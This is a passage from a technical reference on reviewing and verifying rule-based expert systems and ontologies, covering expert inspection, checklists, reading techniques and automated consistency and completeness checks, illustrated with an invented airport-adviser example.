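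It is risky for one person to act as both domain expert and knowledge engineer. When this happens, the Federal Highway Administration's handbook asks for a second domain expert to confirm the technical content. Kelley and colleagues disagreed with the many developers they met who thought it best for the expert simply to build the system. They cited the knowledge engineering paradox, which holds that the more competent experts become, the less able they are to describe the knowledge they use. An expert who reviews a model they built is likely to fill its gaps from memory without noticing them. In Kelley and colleagues' survey, 59% of respondents had the domain expert check the knowledge base, but that figure doesn't show how often the expert had also written it.

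The highway handbook bases the size of the review on how serious a failure would be. The developers can check a simple system themselves if a failure would only be inconvenient. At the next level, two other members of the organisation join them. If a failure could kill someone, a separate team must review the system, however simple it is. *Verification and Validation Guidelines for High Integrity Systems* (Hecht, Hecht and colleagues, 1995) distinguishes degrees of separation: an independent person, department or organisation.

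A review also needs safeguards so that people speak candidly. Fagan insisted that managers never use inspection results to appraise programmers. The handbook focuses more on politeness between experts, and suggests that someone other than the expert behind a model should present it to outside experts, in case professional courtesy softens their criticism. It also calls for the people who will use the system to speak for themselves, because they know both how the manual prescribes the work and how it is done in the field.

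### Helping experts who cannot read the formal language

Preece recommends showing experts the conceptual model, which spares them from reading the rule language. Someone still has to make sure that the formal rules match the model.

The handbook advises having experts list the critical cases in their own words before they see any rules. Critical cases are inputs for which a wrong answer could have unacceptable consequences. Experts draw on general principles and on particular jobs they remember. Those who see the rules first tend to think in the variables the model already has, so they may overlook one that is missing. For example, if the model has no variable for "airport closed", they may not think of closures. Other experts then add to the list until new interviews produce no new cases.

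Next, knowledge engineers who did not build the model compare each plain statement with its formal version to judge whether they are equivalent. The handbook acknowledges that developers rarely do this, but its own example shows why they should. Rule 6 of its small investment adviser concludes that a client has no discretionary income if savings are $3,000 or less, *or* if the client owns neither a boat nor a luxury car. The handbook's translation into CLIPS, a rule language, requires *both* conditions, although the correct wording appears in a comment just above the code. As a result, a client with $2,000 and a boat fits neither rule 5, which needs savings above $3,000, nor rule 6. If that client also buys lottery tickets, the program recommends nothing, although its specification says that it must always suggest an investment.

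Paraphrasing a rule helps reviewers find errors in its meaning. The handbook prints two versions of rule 3 from the same adviser. In one, people who buy lottery tickets or own stocks have a high tolerance for risk, and in the other they have a low one. Both versions pass the handbook's completeness and consistency checks because swapping the labels leaves the logic intact. But a financial adviser will object at once if a reader says aloud that people who buy lottery tickets are averse to risk.

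Paraphrases need careful wording, especially for ontologies. Suppose an axiom restricts an airport's runways to paved ones. In standard ontology logic, an airport with no runways also satisfies this axiom, so "Airports have paved runways" is an inaccurate paraphrase. "Every runway an airport has, if it has any, is paved" is clumsier but correct. Someone other than the author should write the paraphrase from the formal text, because the author may well describe the intended rule instead of the written one.

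Diagrams suit knowledge that experts apply in a definite order. The handbook recommends drawing a decision tree for the expert, who can follow each branch and see where one is missing. Worked cases need even less explanation. The knowledge engineer runs typical and critical cases and shows the expert only the rules that fire. This keeps the reading short but doesn't reveal missing rules, so the expert should predict the answer before seeing the program's. The cases should also make rules interact. Kelley and colleagues found that developers generally tested each rule as if it were independent, which would miss the conflict between R2 and R3.

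### Dividing a large model

Reviewers have to divide a model with several hundred rules into parts that they can follow. The handbook's method, called partitioning, works backwards from conclusions:

1. Choose a conclusion, such as the client's tolerance for risk.
2. Collect every rule that sets it.
3. Add the variables those rules use, except any that are the goal of another group.
4. Collect the rules that set the added variables, and repeat until no more rules turn up.

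The six rules of the investment adviser fall into three pairs, which determine risk tolerance, discretionary income and the final recommendation. For each pair, experts check whether the rules are correct and whether any condition or rule is missing. They start with the final recommendation and work back to the inputs.

Partitioning also reduces the number of distinct cases to examine. The handbook calls these cases Hoffman regions. Each region is a set of inputs across which each condition in the rules keeps the same truth value. The simplest version of the investment adviser asks four yes-or-no questions, so it has 2⁴ = 16 regions. With partitioning, each of the three groups has two inputs with two values, which makes 3 × 2² = 12 regions. The reduction is small here but grows quickly with the number of questions. Twenty yes-or-no questions give 2²⁰ regions, just over a million. If they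 are divided into five groups of four, and each group passes one yes-or-no conclusion to a final group, there are only 5 × 2⁴ + 2⁵ = 112.

If no expert is available to suggest the groups, a program can look for them. It builds a matrix M with one row and one column for each variable, and enters 1 wherever the row variable directly helps to set the column variable. M² shows influence through one intermediate variable, M³ through two, and so on. The program adds these powers until no new entries appear, then changes every number above zero to 1. The result is a complete table of which variables affect which. Variables that depend on nearly the same inputs are candidates for one group. The handbook still recommends groups chosen by experts over these, because they reflect how experts think about the subject and make later maintenance easier.

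Dividing a review among groups can leave faults undetected where the parts meet. In the airport adviser, one group might approve R1 as a definition of "suitable" based on runway and weather. Another might approve R2 on the assumption that a suitable airport must also be open. Both decisions would be reasonable, but the program would still recommend closed airports. Someone therefore has to compare what each shared term means in the different parts.

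The handbook describes PAMEX, a road-maintenance system with 327 rules that sorts problems by how much is known about the pavement, its condition index and how long the repair should last. Each of these criteria has three levels, which gives 27 combinations, and a small expert system handles each one. Reviewers of a model divided this way must confirm that every problem reaches exactly one of the 27. The handbook gives the levels of the condition index as above 2.8, between 2.8 and 2.0, and below 2.0, so a careful reviewer would ask where a road scoring exactly 2.8 belongs.

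Quick Medical Reference, an adviser on internal medicine, covered nearly a thousand diseases, and its developers divided the work by medical speciality. For each narrow subject, such as hepatitis B, they brought in a committee of experts to discuss that part of the knowledge base and reach a consensus on it. A Federal Highway Administration handbook cites this as an example of careful validation, arguing that several experts are more likely to catch an error than one. That is plausible, and the procedure does have experts review every part of the model. But the handbook doesn't report how many errors the committees caught. It also says the committees created the knowledge as well as validating it, so they were partly reviewing their own work.

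### When experts disagree

The handbook's true-or-false panels for validating assumptions do not have to be unanimous. The handbook accepts a statement as reasonably validated if seven of eight experts choose "true", because the chance of at least seven doing so by tossing coins is 9/256, or about 3.5%. With four experts, one dissenter is too many, because coin-tossing would produce at least three "true" answers 5 times in 16.

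Disagreement over many statements may mean that the experts approach the whole subject differently. To find out, the knowledge engineer compares their complete sets of answers and looks for clusters of people who answer alike. The handbook offers four responses to more than one cluster:

- Leave out an isolated expert, if other experts confirm that the view is a rare one and the mainstream approach solves the problems at hand.
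- Build the model on the school of thought that gets the best results, and use only its members as reviewers.
- Build a separate subsystem for each school and combine their answers in a weighted vote.
- Investigate the dispute, and consider whether the field agrees enough to support a reliable system at all.

For a safety-relevant model, reviewers should investigate a disagreement before relying on a vote, because the count doesn't show whether a lone dissenter is out of date or is the only pilot on the panel who has landed the heavier aircraft. The log should therefore record the reason for a dissent as well as the number of dissenters. Adopting the stricter opinion until the disagreement is settled is not always safe. For example, a longer minimum runway rules out airports that a crew with little fuel may need.

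### One meeting about the airport adviser

In an invented review of the airport adviser, the moderator first sends the package back because R1 cites no source. The author adds a page number from the aircraft manual but does not reread the page. The package now meets the entry criteria and includes a software report listing three anomalies: R2 conflicts with R3, R4 is redundant, and a 1,500 m runway produces no output.

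Six people attend, and the moderator keeps the log. A second knowledge engineer reads R1 aloud: "An airport is suitable if its runway is at least 1,800 metres long and the weather is above minima." The pilot looked up the cited page during preparation and says that the figure there is 2,100 m. The author starts to explain that 1,800 m came from an earlier aircraft, but the moderator logs the fault and moves on. The independent reviewer asks whether 2,100 m is enough on a wet runway. Nobody is sure, so the moderator logs the question.

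The safety engineer asks what the crew will see if the weather report is missing. The second knowledge engineer answers that this reasoner treats unknown conditions as false, so the airport will not appear. The pilot does not object to leaving out airports whose runways are too short, but points out that the crew could not tell an unsuitable airport from one with no weather report.

For R2 and R3, the reader uses the worked case of a closed airport with a long runway, good weather and plenty of fuel. The program displays both "recommend" and "do not recommend", and the safety engineer rates the finding as major. R4 puzzles the pilot, who asks what the hospital is for. The author remembers a request about sick passengers that nobody followed up.

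| No. | Rule | Finding | Type and severity | Raised by | Status and owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R1 | Minimum runway is 1,800 m; the manual requires 2,100 m | Wrong, major | Pilot | To fix: author |
| 2 | R1 | Does 2,100 m apply to a wet runway? | Question, severity open | Independent reviewer | To answer: pilot |
| 3 | R1 | With no weather report, an airport disappears without explanation | Missing, major | Safety engineer | To decide: pilots; then author |
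| 4 | R2, R3 | A closed airport can receive both answers | Missing condition, major | Second knowledge engineer | To fix: author |
| 5 | R4 | The hospital condition never changes the advice | Extra, minor; repair with no. 4 | Pilot | To clarify: airline medical staff |
| 6 | R1 | No output for a 1,500 m runway | Anomaly, intended | Software report | Noted, no action |

The adviser fails the exit criteria, with three major findings open.

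### Reviewing a change

The repairs will change R1, R2 and R4 and add a rule for missing reports, so Fagan's 5% threshold requires another inspection of the whole adviser. In a model this small, any change would trigger one. The threshold works badly for large models. In a base of 1,000 rules, correcting R1 alone would change only 0.1% of the rules, yet it could alter every recommendation that depends on a suitable airport.

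Dependencies between rules are a better guide to the scope of a new review than the amount of edited text, and reviewers can find them in the table of influences that the handbook uses for partitioning. The reviewers should read the changed rule, every rule that uses its conclusion directly or indirectly, and every rule that reaches the same conclusion or an opposing one. After a repair to R2, they should therefore also read R3 and R4, which a maintainer might otherwise forget, although neither rule uses R2's conclusion. The team should also rerun the worked cases from earlier reviews, since a repair can introduce a new fault. Fagan recommended a simple inspection even of small fixes for this reason.

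Developers may underestimate how often changes to their systems cause unexpected behaviour. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 77% of respondents said this happened only occasionally. But their projects seldom tested how rules interact, so some of the effects could easily have gone unnoticed.

The IEEE standard leaves it to each project to decide when a review is necessary, so the project has to write down its own triggers. These should include an edited rule, a new version of the reasoner, and a new use, such as fitting the adviser to a different aircraft. The handbook also warns that a knowledge base that was correct when written can become wrong because the knowledge has changed. If the manufacturer raises the minimum runway length to 2,200 m, R1 becomes wrong, but version control will show no change. Someone therefore has to watch for new editions of the manual and look up which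 rules cite the revised pages.

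## What belongs on the checklist?

A checklist gives every reviewer the same questions, so a review depends less on what each person happens to think of. The best-known lists for knowledge models were written for other purposes, such as tidying a classification, publishing a biomedical ontology or running a hospital's ordering software. They all contain questions worth borrowing, but they leave out much of what can make a model dangerous.

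### OntoClean and the "is a" link

Nicola Guarino and Christopher Welty introduced OntoClean in 2000 as a method for checking the "is a" links in an ontology. It mainly tests whether a concept applies to its instances necessarily. *Evaluating Ontological Decisions with OntoClean* uses the example of persons and students. "Person" is rigid because nobody can stop being a person, while "student" is anti-rigid because any student can stop being one. A rigid concept cannot be a kind of an anti-rigid one. If every person were necessarily a student, nobody could stop being a student.

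"Pedestrian" works like "student", since people stop being pedestrians when they get into a car. If a self-driving car's ontology placed "person" under "pedestrian", its reasoner would classify the driver as a pedestrian. Few engineers would make that mistake, but less obvious versions are common. *Evaluating Ontological Decisions with Ontoclean* reports that modellers frequently place "engine" under "car part", although an engine moved to a boat is still an engine and no longer a car part. An aviation ontology that made "airport" a kind of "open facility" would have the same flaw, and a reasoner would infer that every airport is open.

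OntoClean also covers identity (how to tell whether two things are the same) and unity (what makes something a whole). In a case from practice, somebody wrongly proposed that a time interval is a kind of time duration. An interval has a duration but isn't one, since 1:00–2:00 on Tuesday and 2:00–3:00 on Wednesday are different intervals with the same duration, an hour.

Guarino and Welty (2004), in *An Overview of OntoClean*, give four constraints for a concept P that sits below a concept Q:

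1. If Q is anti-rigid, P must be anti-rigid.
2. If Q has a criterion of identity, P must have the same one.
3. If Q has a criterion of unity, P must have the same one.
4. If the instances of Q need not be wholes, the same must hold for P. "Ocean" therefore cannot sit under "water".

Software can check the constraints once somebody has labelled the concepts, but choosing the labels takes judgement. Guarino and Welty say that OntoClean is meant to show the consequences of a modeller's choices, not to decide what a concept really is. Seeing those consequences can still settle arguments. Alan Rector, an experienced builder of medical ontologies, told them that the method cut the time he spent arguing with doctors about his models.

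OntoClean's main limit for safety use is that it covers only the hierarchy of concepts. It does not include checks on whether a runway length is right or what harm a wrong one could do.

### Lists for publishing an ontology

The OBO Foundry, a community that sets common standards for biomedical ontologies, evaluates the ontologies that developers submit. Its *Principles* require an ontology to have a clear scope, documented procedures for new versions and a named person responsible for it. They also require developers to create a new term with a new identifier if a new definition would substantially change what the existing term refers to. In the airport adviser, this requirement would stop somebody from redefining "suitable" for a lighter aircraft while R2 still used the old meaning.

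The principles require written definitions only for most classes, but a safety review needs a definition for every term that a rule uses. The principles also do not cover hazards, missing inputs or reasoning time.

*MIRO* (Matentzoglu, Malone and colleagues, 2018) gives guidelines on what a published description of an ontology should contain. Three experts wrote a draft, and 110 developers, users and reviewers of ontologies rated the importance of each item. Most items are mandatory, including the scope, the method of gathering knowledge, testing and a plan for keeping the ontology up to date. The location of the source knowledge is only recommended, because respondents ranked it 29th out of 30. For a safety-relevant model, it belongs near the top of the checklist, since without it nobody can compare R1 with the manual. Developers ranked testing 24th, which Matentzoglu and colleagues found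 worrying.

They then looked for the items in 15 recent journal papers. Four papers mentioned testing, one mentioned a versioning policy, and none had a plan for keeping the ontology up to date. Even these figures may be too high, because a single sentence about testing counted as much as a full account.

### Lists for expert systems and clinical rules

In the early 1990s, Gilstrap's *Validation and Verification of Expert Systems* merged several earlier lists into a checklist for NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Most entries are single words, such as "modularity" and "robustness", so reviewers have to work out what to look for. Correctness of structure is defined as "freedom from contradiction", but R1's runway length meets that definition despite being wrong. Gilstrap's list of special tests is more useful. It includes checks on whether the system's explanations are correct, what the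 system's boundaries are, and whether the expert really has the expertise.

The Federal Highway Administration's handbook has questions that a domain expert can answer directly. For each conclusion, the knowledge engineer lists the inputs the model uses and asks the expert whether any are missing or unnecessary. The engineer repeats this with independent experts until the list stops changing.

The handbook also has a check for rule bases that attach a confidence between 0 and 1 to each conclusion. The check compares rules that reach the same conclusion. For each rule, a condition scores 1 if the rule requires it, 0 if the rule requires its opposite and 0.5 if the rule does not mention it. The distance between two rules is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their scores. R2 and R4 differ only in the hospital condition, which R2 does not mention and R4 requires, so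 the distance is √(0.5 − 1)² = 0.5. Rules this close should normally have similar confidences. If R2 had 0.9 and R4 had 0.5, a reviewer would ask whether an expert meant the difference or two experts had supplied the numbers separately. The handbook attributes differences of 0.1, and possibly 0.2, to expert judgement.

Hospitals have newer lists for clinical decision support, which is software that advises or warns clinicians, for example when they order a drug. *Computerized Provider Order Entry with Decision Support* (2025), from ONC, the US government's health-technology office, contains eight recommended practices. A team of clinicians and technical staff rates each practice from "not implemented" to "fully implemented" and records the follow-up work and who is responsible for it. One practice is to have clinicians from several disciplines develop, review and update the rules. Its guidance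 includes reviewing the rules again whenever the drug database or a medical terminology changes. Because the ratings cover how a hospital manages its rules, a hospital could earn the top rating and still have a rule with a dose limit high enough to be lethal.

*Best practices for preventing malfunctions in rule-based clinical decision support alerts* (Wright, Ash and colleagues, 2018) reports a Delphi study, in which experts rate proposals over several rounds. A panel of 28 experts cut an initial list of 72 practices to 47, and 25 of the experts then rated each remaining practice for importance and feasibility. The list and ratings are informed opinion, and the study did not measure whether the practices prevent faults. Wright and colleagues call the 47 practices an ideal that not every organisation has the staff and money to follow.

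Past malfunctions suggest more specific questions. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases in which an alert appeared wrongly or failed to appear. A common cause was a group of medication routes that included some by which a drug does not reach the whole body. A reviewer who sees only the group's name in a rule would miss this. The name of an input can also be misleading. According to *An overview of clinical decision support systems*, a hospital's "medication list" may actually show what the pharmacy dispensed, which patients may not be taking. *Evidence-based usability design principles for medication alerting systems* includes a check for out-of-date data.

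A rule can also go wrong when nobody has changed it. At the Mayo Clinic, overrides of an alert about isolating infectious patients suddenly jumped. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) found no logical error in the alert and no change to it. The rise came around the time the clinic ended universal masking, and interviews suggested this was one of several causes. Reviewers therefore need to ask which working practices a rule depends on.

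### Words that rules share with a learned component

Many systems combine rules with a component that has learned from data, such as a classifier that labels what a camera sees. Suppose a self-driving car has a rule to give way to pedestrians at crossings. The people who wrote the rule counted wheelchair users and people pushing bicycles as pedestrians, but the people who labelled the training images put wheelchair users under "other" and anyone with a bicycle under "cyclist". The rule will fail to protect either group. A logical check cannot reveal this, because the rule and the classifier use the same word, "pedestrian". A reviewer has to compare the rule's definition with the labelling instructions and look through borderline images.

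OntoClean's question about identity helps here too. "Pedestrian" is a temporary label for a person, and a classifier may change it from one moment to the next. If the system stores the person's speed and direction under that label, it can lose that data whenever the label changes.

Information about uncertainty can also be lost before it reaches the rules. A classifier usually produces a score, but an ordinary rule needs true or false, so somebody has to choose a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, an object that scores 0.6 as a pedestrian reaches the rules as "no pedestrian", just as an empty road would. Reviewers should find out who chose the threshold, on what evidence, and what the car does when the score is just below it.

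ONC recommends that a system with a predictive model adequately explain the model's calculations. Such an explanation may help a clinician judge one recommendation, but it does not show that a word means the same thing in the model and in the rules.

### A specimen checklist

The checklist below is this reference's synthesis, and nobody has tested it. "Yes" is the acceptable answer to every question, and an answer counts only with the evidence beside it. The last column gives the source of each borrowed question. Most of the borrowed questions are reworded or stricter here.

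| No. | Property | Question | Evidence to record | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Consistency | Have experts listed the conclusions that exclude each other? | The list and the experts' names | Preece and Shinghal |
| 2 | Consistency | Does every contradiction that software reports have a repair or a reason? | The report, with decisions | New |
| 3 | Consistency | Are all concepts below a temporary concept temporary too? | A label for each concept | Guarino and Welty |
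| 4 | Completeness | Do independent experts agree that each conclusion uses every input it needs? | Inputs listed by conclusion | Federal Highway Administration |
| 5 | Completeness | Does every permitted case produce an answer or a visible refusal? | The cases that produce neither | Preece and Shinghal |
| 6 | Correctness | Does every number, "and", "or" and "not" match the source? | The source's words beside the rule | New |
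| 7 | Correctness | Does every named group have the right members? | The full membership, with an expert's decision | Wright and colleagues on medication routes |
| 8 | Correctness | Do similar rules have similar confidences, or a reason for the difference? | The pairs that differ by more than 0.2 | Federal Highway Administration |
| 9 | Task fit | Does the model have a written scope that names excluded uses? | The scope | OBO Foundry |
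| 10 | Task fit | Does some required output depend on every concept and condition? | A list of unused items | Federal Highway Administration |
| 11 | Traceability | Does every rule cite a source, edition and page? | The citations | Matentzoglu and colleagues |
| 12 | Traceability | Does every conclusion that could cause harm link to a hazard? | The entry in the hazard analysis | New |
| 13 | Intelligibility | Does every term in a rule have a plain definition? | The definitions | OBO Foundry |
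| 14 | Intelligibility | Does the explanation on the screen match the rules that fired? | Worked cases | Gilstrap |
| 15 | Bounded reasoning time | Does an analysis show that every answer arrives in time? | The analysis and the hardware | Matentzoglu and colleagues |
| 16 | Maintainability | Does the project have a list of events that trigger a new review? | The list, including new code lists and retraining | ONC |
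| 17 | Maintainability | Does a term get a new identifier when its meaning changes? | The change log | OBO Foundry |
| 18 | Inputs | Does every input mean in practice what the rules assume? | A statement from the people who supply it | *An overview of clinical decision support systems* |
| 19 | Inputs | Does every missing, late or uncertain input have a safe response? | A test of each | *Evidence-based usability design principles*, for late data; otherwise new |
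| 20 | Learned components | Does each shared word cover the same things in the rules and in the training labels? | Both definitions and the borderline examples | New |
| 21 | Learned components | Do the rules have a safe response at every level of classifier confidence? | The thresholds, who chose them and test results | New |
| 22 | Learned components | Does the system keep track of a thing when its label changes? | A test with a changed label | Adapted from Guarino and Welty |

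Question 6 will usually take far longer than question 11, but it is the one that exposes a wrong runway length.

### The checklist applied to the airport adviser

If reviewers apply the list to the original four rules after the author has added a page number to R1, question 11 gets a "yes" because every rule now cites a source. The table shows nine questions that get a "no".

| No. | What the reviewers record |
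|---|---|
| 2 | R2 recommends closed airports and R3 forbids them |
| 4 | No rule uses the state of the runway surface, such as whether it is wet |
| 5 | An airport with a 1,500 m runway disappears from the list without a reason |
| 6 | R1 has 1,800 m; the cited page has 2,100 m |
| 9 | The scope does not name an aircraft type |
| 10 | No advice depends on R4's hospital condition |
| 13 | "Nearby" has no definition in R4 |
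| 18 | R1 uses the weather now, but the aircraft may land an hour later |
| 19 | With no weather report, an airport disappears without a warning |

The invented review meeting missed three of these problems: the scope, the word "nearby" and the time of the weather report. The missing scope probably explains the wrong runway length, because 1,800 m was right for the earlier aircraft. The meeting also accepted the silence about the 1,500 m runway as intended, but question 5 requires a visible refusal. The example is invented too, so these results illustrate the questions but are not evidence that they work.

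Questions 20 to 22 do not apply, and the reviewers should record why. They would apply if the airline added a language model to read closure notices. R3 depends on whether an airport will be closed when the aircraft arrives. If the people who prepared the model's training examples marked an airport "closed" whenever it closed for any part of the day, R3 would rule out airports that a crew could safely use.

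### Reading by checklist or by perspective

Reviewers can work without a common list. *The Role of Cognitive Abilities in Requirements Inspection* (2026) distinguishes three reading techniques. In ad hoc reading, reviewers rely on their own interests and experience. In checklist-based reading, they all follow the same list. In perspective-based reading, each reviewer takes the viewpoint of a particular user of the document. In *An Efficient Approach for Reviewing Security-Related Aspects in Agile Requirements Specifications* (2020), for example, an inspector reads requirements as a tester and works out how to generate test cases from them.

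A tester who writes cases for R1 has to choose a value for the weather, and so may soon ask what happens when there is no value. A maintainer who rehearses a repair to R2 will probably notice R4. A pilot who imagines being short of fuel will want to know why an airport is not on the list. But none of the three has a reason to open the aircraft manual, so they could all miss the wrong runway length unless somebody else checks the model against its sources.

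Researchers have compared the techniques in controlled experiments on requirements, program code and design diagrams, so their results are only indirect evidence for knowledge models. The early results favoured perspectives. In *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* (1996), Basili, Green and colleagues had professional developers read general and NASA requirements documents. Teams that used perspectives covered the documents significantly better than teams that used their usual technique. *On the Impact of the Model-based Representation of Inconsistencies to Manual Reviews* (2017) describes two replications, by He and Carver and by Maldonado and colleagues, that supported this finding. It also describes an experiment by Miller and colleagues with 50 trained students, in which perspectives worked better than a checklist on requirements written in ordinary language.

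Other experiments found little or no difference. *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009) reports no significant difference between the two techniques in faults found, effort or false alarms when reviewers worked together online. It cites two earlier experiments on requirements, by Porter and Votta and by Lanubile and Visaggio, in which checklists also did no better than ad hoc reading. In Giedre Sabaliauskaite and colleagues' experiment on design diagrams, reviewers found 70% of the faults with a checklist and 69% with perspectives, though the checklist took longer.

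Despite the early promise, *What do we know about perspective-based reading?* (Ciolkowski, 2009), a meta-analysis combining the results of many experiments, found no clear benefit from perspectives. On requirements documents, teams that used them did better than teams that read ad hoc but worse than teams that used checklists. Ciolkowski also found strong signs that the experimenters may have influenced the results (researcher bias), which is a good reason to discount the most favourable studies.

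On this evidence, a team has no strong reason to replace a checklist with perspectives. It can combine the two by giving each reviewer the questions that suit their role. The pilot could take questions 4, 9, 18 and 19, and the second knowledge engineer could take 5, 10 and 14. One person should take only question 6, because answering it takes the most patience. Dividing the list also means that no one has to answer all 22 questions for every rule. However, no experiment has tested this arrangement on a knowledge model.

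### The box-ticking objection

A common objection to checklists is that people learn to tick the boxes instead of examining the work. R1's author did this by adding a page number without rereading the page, which allowed an honest "yes" to question 11. The experiments in which checklists did no better than ad hoc reading also partly support the objection, since they suggest that a list alone may add little to a reviewer's experience.

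A checklist works best when it asks for evidence that reviewers can't produce without doing the work. A reviewer who has to copy "2,100 m" from the manual next to "1,800 m" from the rule will almost certainly see the difference. The moderator can also recheck a few answers at random. If nobody has answered "no" to a question in several reviews, the team should make it harder or drop it, because a long list encourages people to hurry.

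A checklist can also lead reviewers to overlook whatever it leaves out. To reduce this risk, the review can start with the experts' own critical cases, before anyone sees the questions, and the checklist can end with a blank section for findings that fit no question. If the same kind of finding keeps turning up there, the checklist should include a question about it.

A harder problem is that reviewers know "yes" is always the acceptable answer. A moderator could mix in some false statements, as in the highway handbook's true-or-false panels, by changing a few numbers in a copy of the rules and seeing whether the reviewers object. The copy would need clear marking so that no altered rule reached an aircraft.

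## What can software check before people review?

Several checklist questions call for lists, such as the contradictions in the rules, the cases with no answer, or the conditions that no advice depends on. Software can produce these lists quickly and without the lapses in attention that human reviewers have. But it only finds clashes between things that people have written down, so the result of each check depends on what they declared first.

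### Comparing rules in pairs and in chains

The simplest programs compare every rule with every other rule. Preece and colleagues describe one called CHECK, which Lockheed developed in the mid-1980s. For each pair of rules, one table records whether the conditions are the same, different, overlapping or in conflict, and a second table does the same for the conclusions. A third table shows which conclusions feed which conditions, which reveals loops. A base of n rules needs n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or six for the airport adviser's four rules. R2 and R4 have the same conclusion, and R4 has all of R2's conditions plus one about the hospital, so CHECK reports R4 as redundant.

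CHECK's conflict test does not detect the conflict between R2 and R3, because it counts two rules as conflicting only if they have the same conditions and opposite conclusions. R2 depends on suitability and fuel, while R3 depends on closure.

To find such conflicts, a program has to trace each conclusion back to the inputs. KB-Reducer, from AT&T Bell Laboratories, starts with the rules that use only inputs and works upwards, storing the smallest sets of inputs that lead to each conclusion. For the adviser it would store:

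- Suitable: runway at least 1,800 m, weather above minima
- Recommend: runway at least 1,800 m, weather above minima, fuel at or above reserve
- Do not recommend: airport closed

Once someone has declared that "recommend" and "do not recommend" exclude each other, KB-Reducer checks whether the inputs that lead to them can occur together. Nothing prevents a closed airport from having a long runway and good weather, so the program reports a potential contradiction. R4 needs a larger set of inputs than R2 to reach the same conclusion, so it adds nothing to the list and is again found redundant.

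Software should not delete redundant rules by itself. Suppose one rule leads from A to B, another from B to C, and a third from A to C. KB-Reducer reports the last two as redundant because either could be removed on its own. If a maintainer deletes both, the system can no longer reach C.

Tracing chains can take a long time. In the worst case, n inputs produce 3ⁿ sets, since each input may be true, false or absent from a set. Real rule bases produce far fewer. KB-Reducer needed about 35,000 sets for a base of 570 rules, which took ten hours on a 1980s workstation.

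### Looking for inputs with no answer

A completeness check tries combinations of inputs and reports those that lead to no conclusion. The adviser has five yes-or-no inputs (long runway, good weather, enough fuel, closed, hospital nearby), which make 32 combinations. The adviser gives no answer for 14 of them. All 14 involve an open airport with a short runway, bad weather or too little fuel. Two other combinations produce both "recommend" and "do not recommend".

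The missing weather report is not among the 14 because the program has only two values for weather, good and bad. If a knowledge engineer adds "no report" as a third value, there are 48 combinations and 22 have no answer. This is why the software report in the invented review meeting listed the short runway, but the missing weather report came up only when the safety engineer asked about it.

Trying every combination of inputs soon becomes impossible. Preece and colleagues mention a 144-rule base with 49 inputs, each with three possible values, which gives about 2.4 × 10²³ combinations. Their program, COVER, generated only about 11,000. It combines only inputs that existing rules connect, so it can miss a gap involving two inputs that no rule connects. It also starts with the smallest combinations. Once it finds that the rules give no answer for a short runway, it doesn't list short runways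 with and without a hospital, so reviewers get a shorter report.

### Checks on ontologies and their data

An ontology reasoner tests a concept by assuming that it has a member and applying all the axioms. It would report the earlier "emergency-only runway" as unsatisfiable only if an axiom makes open and closed mutually exclusive.

Developers often leave out axioms stating that classes exclude each other. *Procedural Knowledge Ontology (PKO)* (2025) reports a deliberate decision to omit them for subclasses. *A Multi-Level Architecture for Reusable Materials Ontologies* (2026), which describes an ontology of ceramics with 5,196 classes, accepts missing exclusions because adding them would slow the reasoner. Both choices may be reasonable for those ontologies, but reviewers of a safety-relevant model can conclude little from a clean reasoner result until they know which exclusions the model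 declares.

Reasoners also ignore definitions written in ordinary language. *VSPO* (2025) notes that they typically miss a mismatch between a concept's definition and its axioms. If the definition of "suitable airport" gave 2,100 m and the axiom gave 1,800 m, the reasoner would use the axiom and report no problem.

The OntOlogy Pitfall Scanner (OOPS!) looks for patterns that often accompany mistakes, such as a concept with no links to the rest of the ontology or a property with no stated range. It rates each as critical, important or minor. It could show the adviser's developers that a term has no written explanation, or that nothing separates open runways from closed ones. *OOPS catalogue of common pitfalls* (Poveda, 2016) also includes pitfalls that depend on the domain or the requirements and that people have to check for by hand.

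Many of the scanner's findings turn out to be harmless. *gUFO* (2026), which presents an ontology of very general concepts, lists 39 findings, and the ontology's developers attribute all of them to intentional design choices. In one case, OOPS! had not inferred that a property inherited its range from a more general property. The developers were judging their own work, so an outside reviewer might have accepted fewer of their explanations. Still, *OOPS! (OntOlogy Pitfall Scanner!)*, which presents the tool, stresses that a pitfall is not necessarily an error.

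SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, checks the data in a knowledge graph. It has been a web standard since 2017. An engineer writes a "shape", a set of conditions for every item of a given class, and the SHACL software lists each item that breaks them. Three shapes would be useful for the adviser:

- Every airport has a current weather report.
- No recommended airport is closed.
- Every recommended airport has a runway of at least 2,100 m.

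The first shape detects a missing report, which an ontology reasoner would treat as unknown. The third shape reveals the fault in R1 as soon as the adviser recommends an airport whose longest runway is 1,950 m, but that check works only if somebody takes the shape's figure from the manual rather than from R1.

*The AnIML Ontology* (2026) describes an ontology for laboratory data whose developers combined these methods. They used OOPS! to look for structural problems and queries to test 40 requirements drawn from competency questions. They then used SHACL to rule out situations that the ontology should not allow. The SHACL step is most like a safety requirement because it starts from what must never happen.

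### Generated tests

Software can also write test inputs. Preece, Talbot and Vignollet, in *Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems*, describe a generator called SYCOJET. It works out which inputs lead to each conclusion, much as KB-Reducer does, and chooses enough cases to exercise a given percentage of the rules. People still have to supply the correct answer for each case.

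The choice of test inputs matters too, especially for numbers. Suppose a generator picks runway lengths at random between 1,000 m and 3,000 m, with good weather and plenty of fuel. R1 and the manual give different answers only from 1,800 m to 2,100 m, which is 15% of the range. Ten random tests would all miss the fault about one time in five (0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20). A generator that tests boundary values, the numbers that appear in the rules, would try 1,800 m straight away. A pilot who looked up the expected answer in the manual would then find the fault.

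In *An Analysis of Output-Based Partition Testing for Heuristic Classification Expert Systems*, Zualkernan and Lin (1993) simulated many possible distributions of faults. Taking the same number of tests from each category of answer exposed no more failures than choosing tests at random. Testing more where failures were common exposed up to 47% more, but a team can do this only if it already has a good idea of where the failures are.

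The table shows what each check would find in the adviser and what people have to supply.

| Check | What people supply | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of rules | Only the rules | R4 is redundant |
| Chains of rules | A declaration that "recommend" and "do not recommend" exclude each other | R2 conflicts with R3; R4 is redundant |
| Completeness | Every possible input, including "no report" | No answer for a short runway or a missing report |
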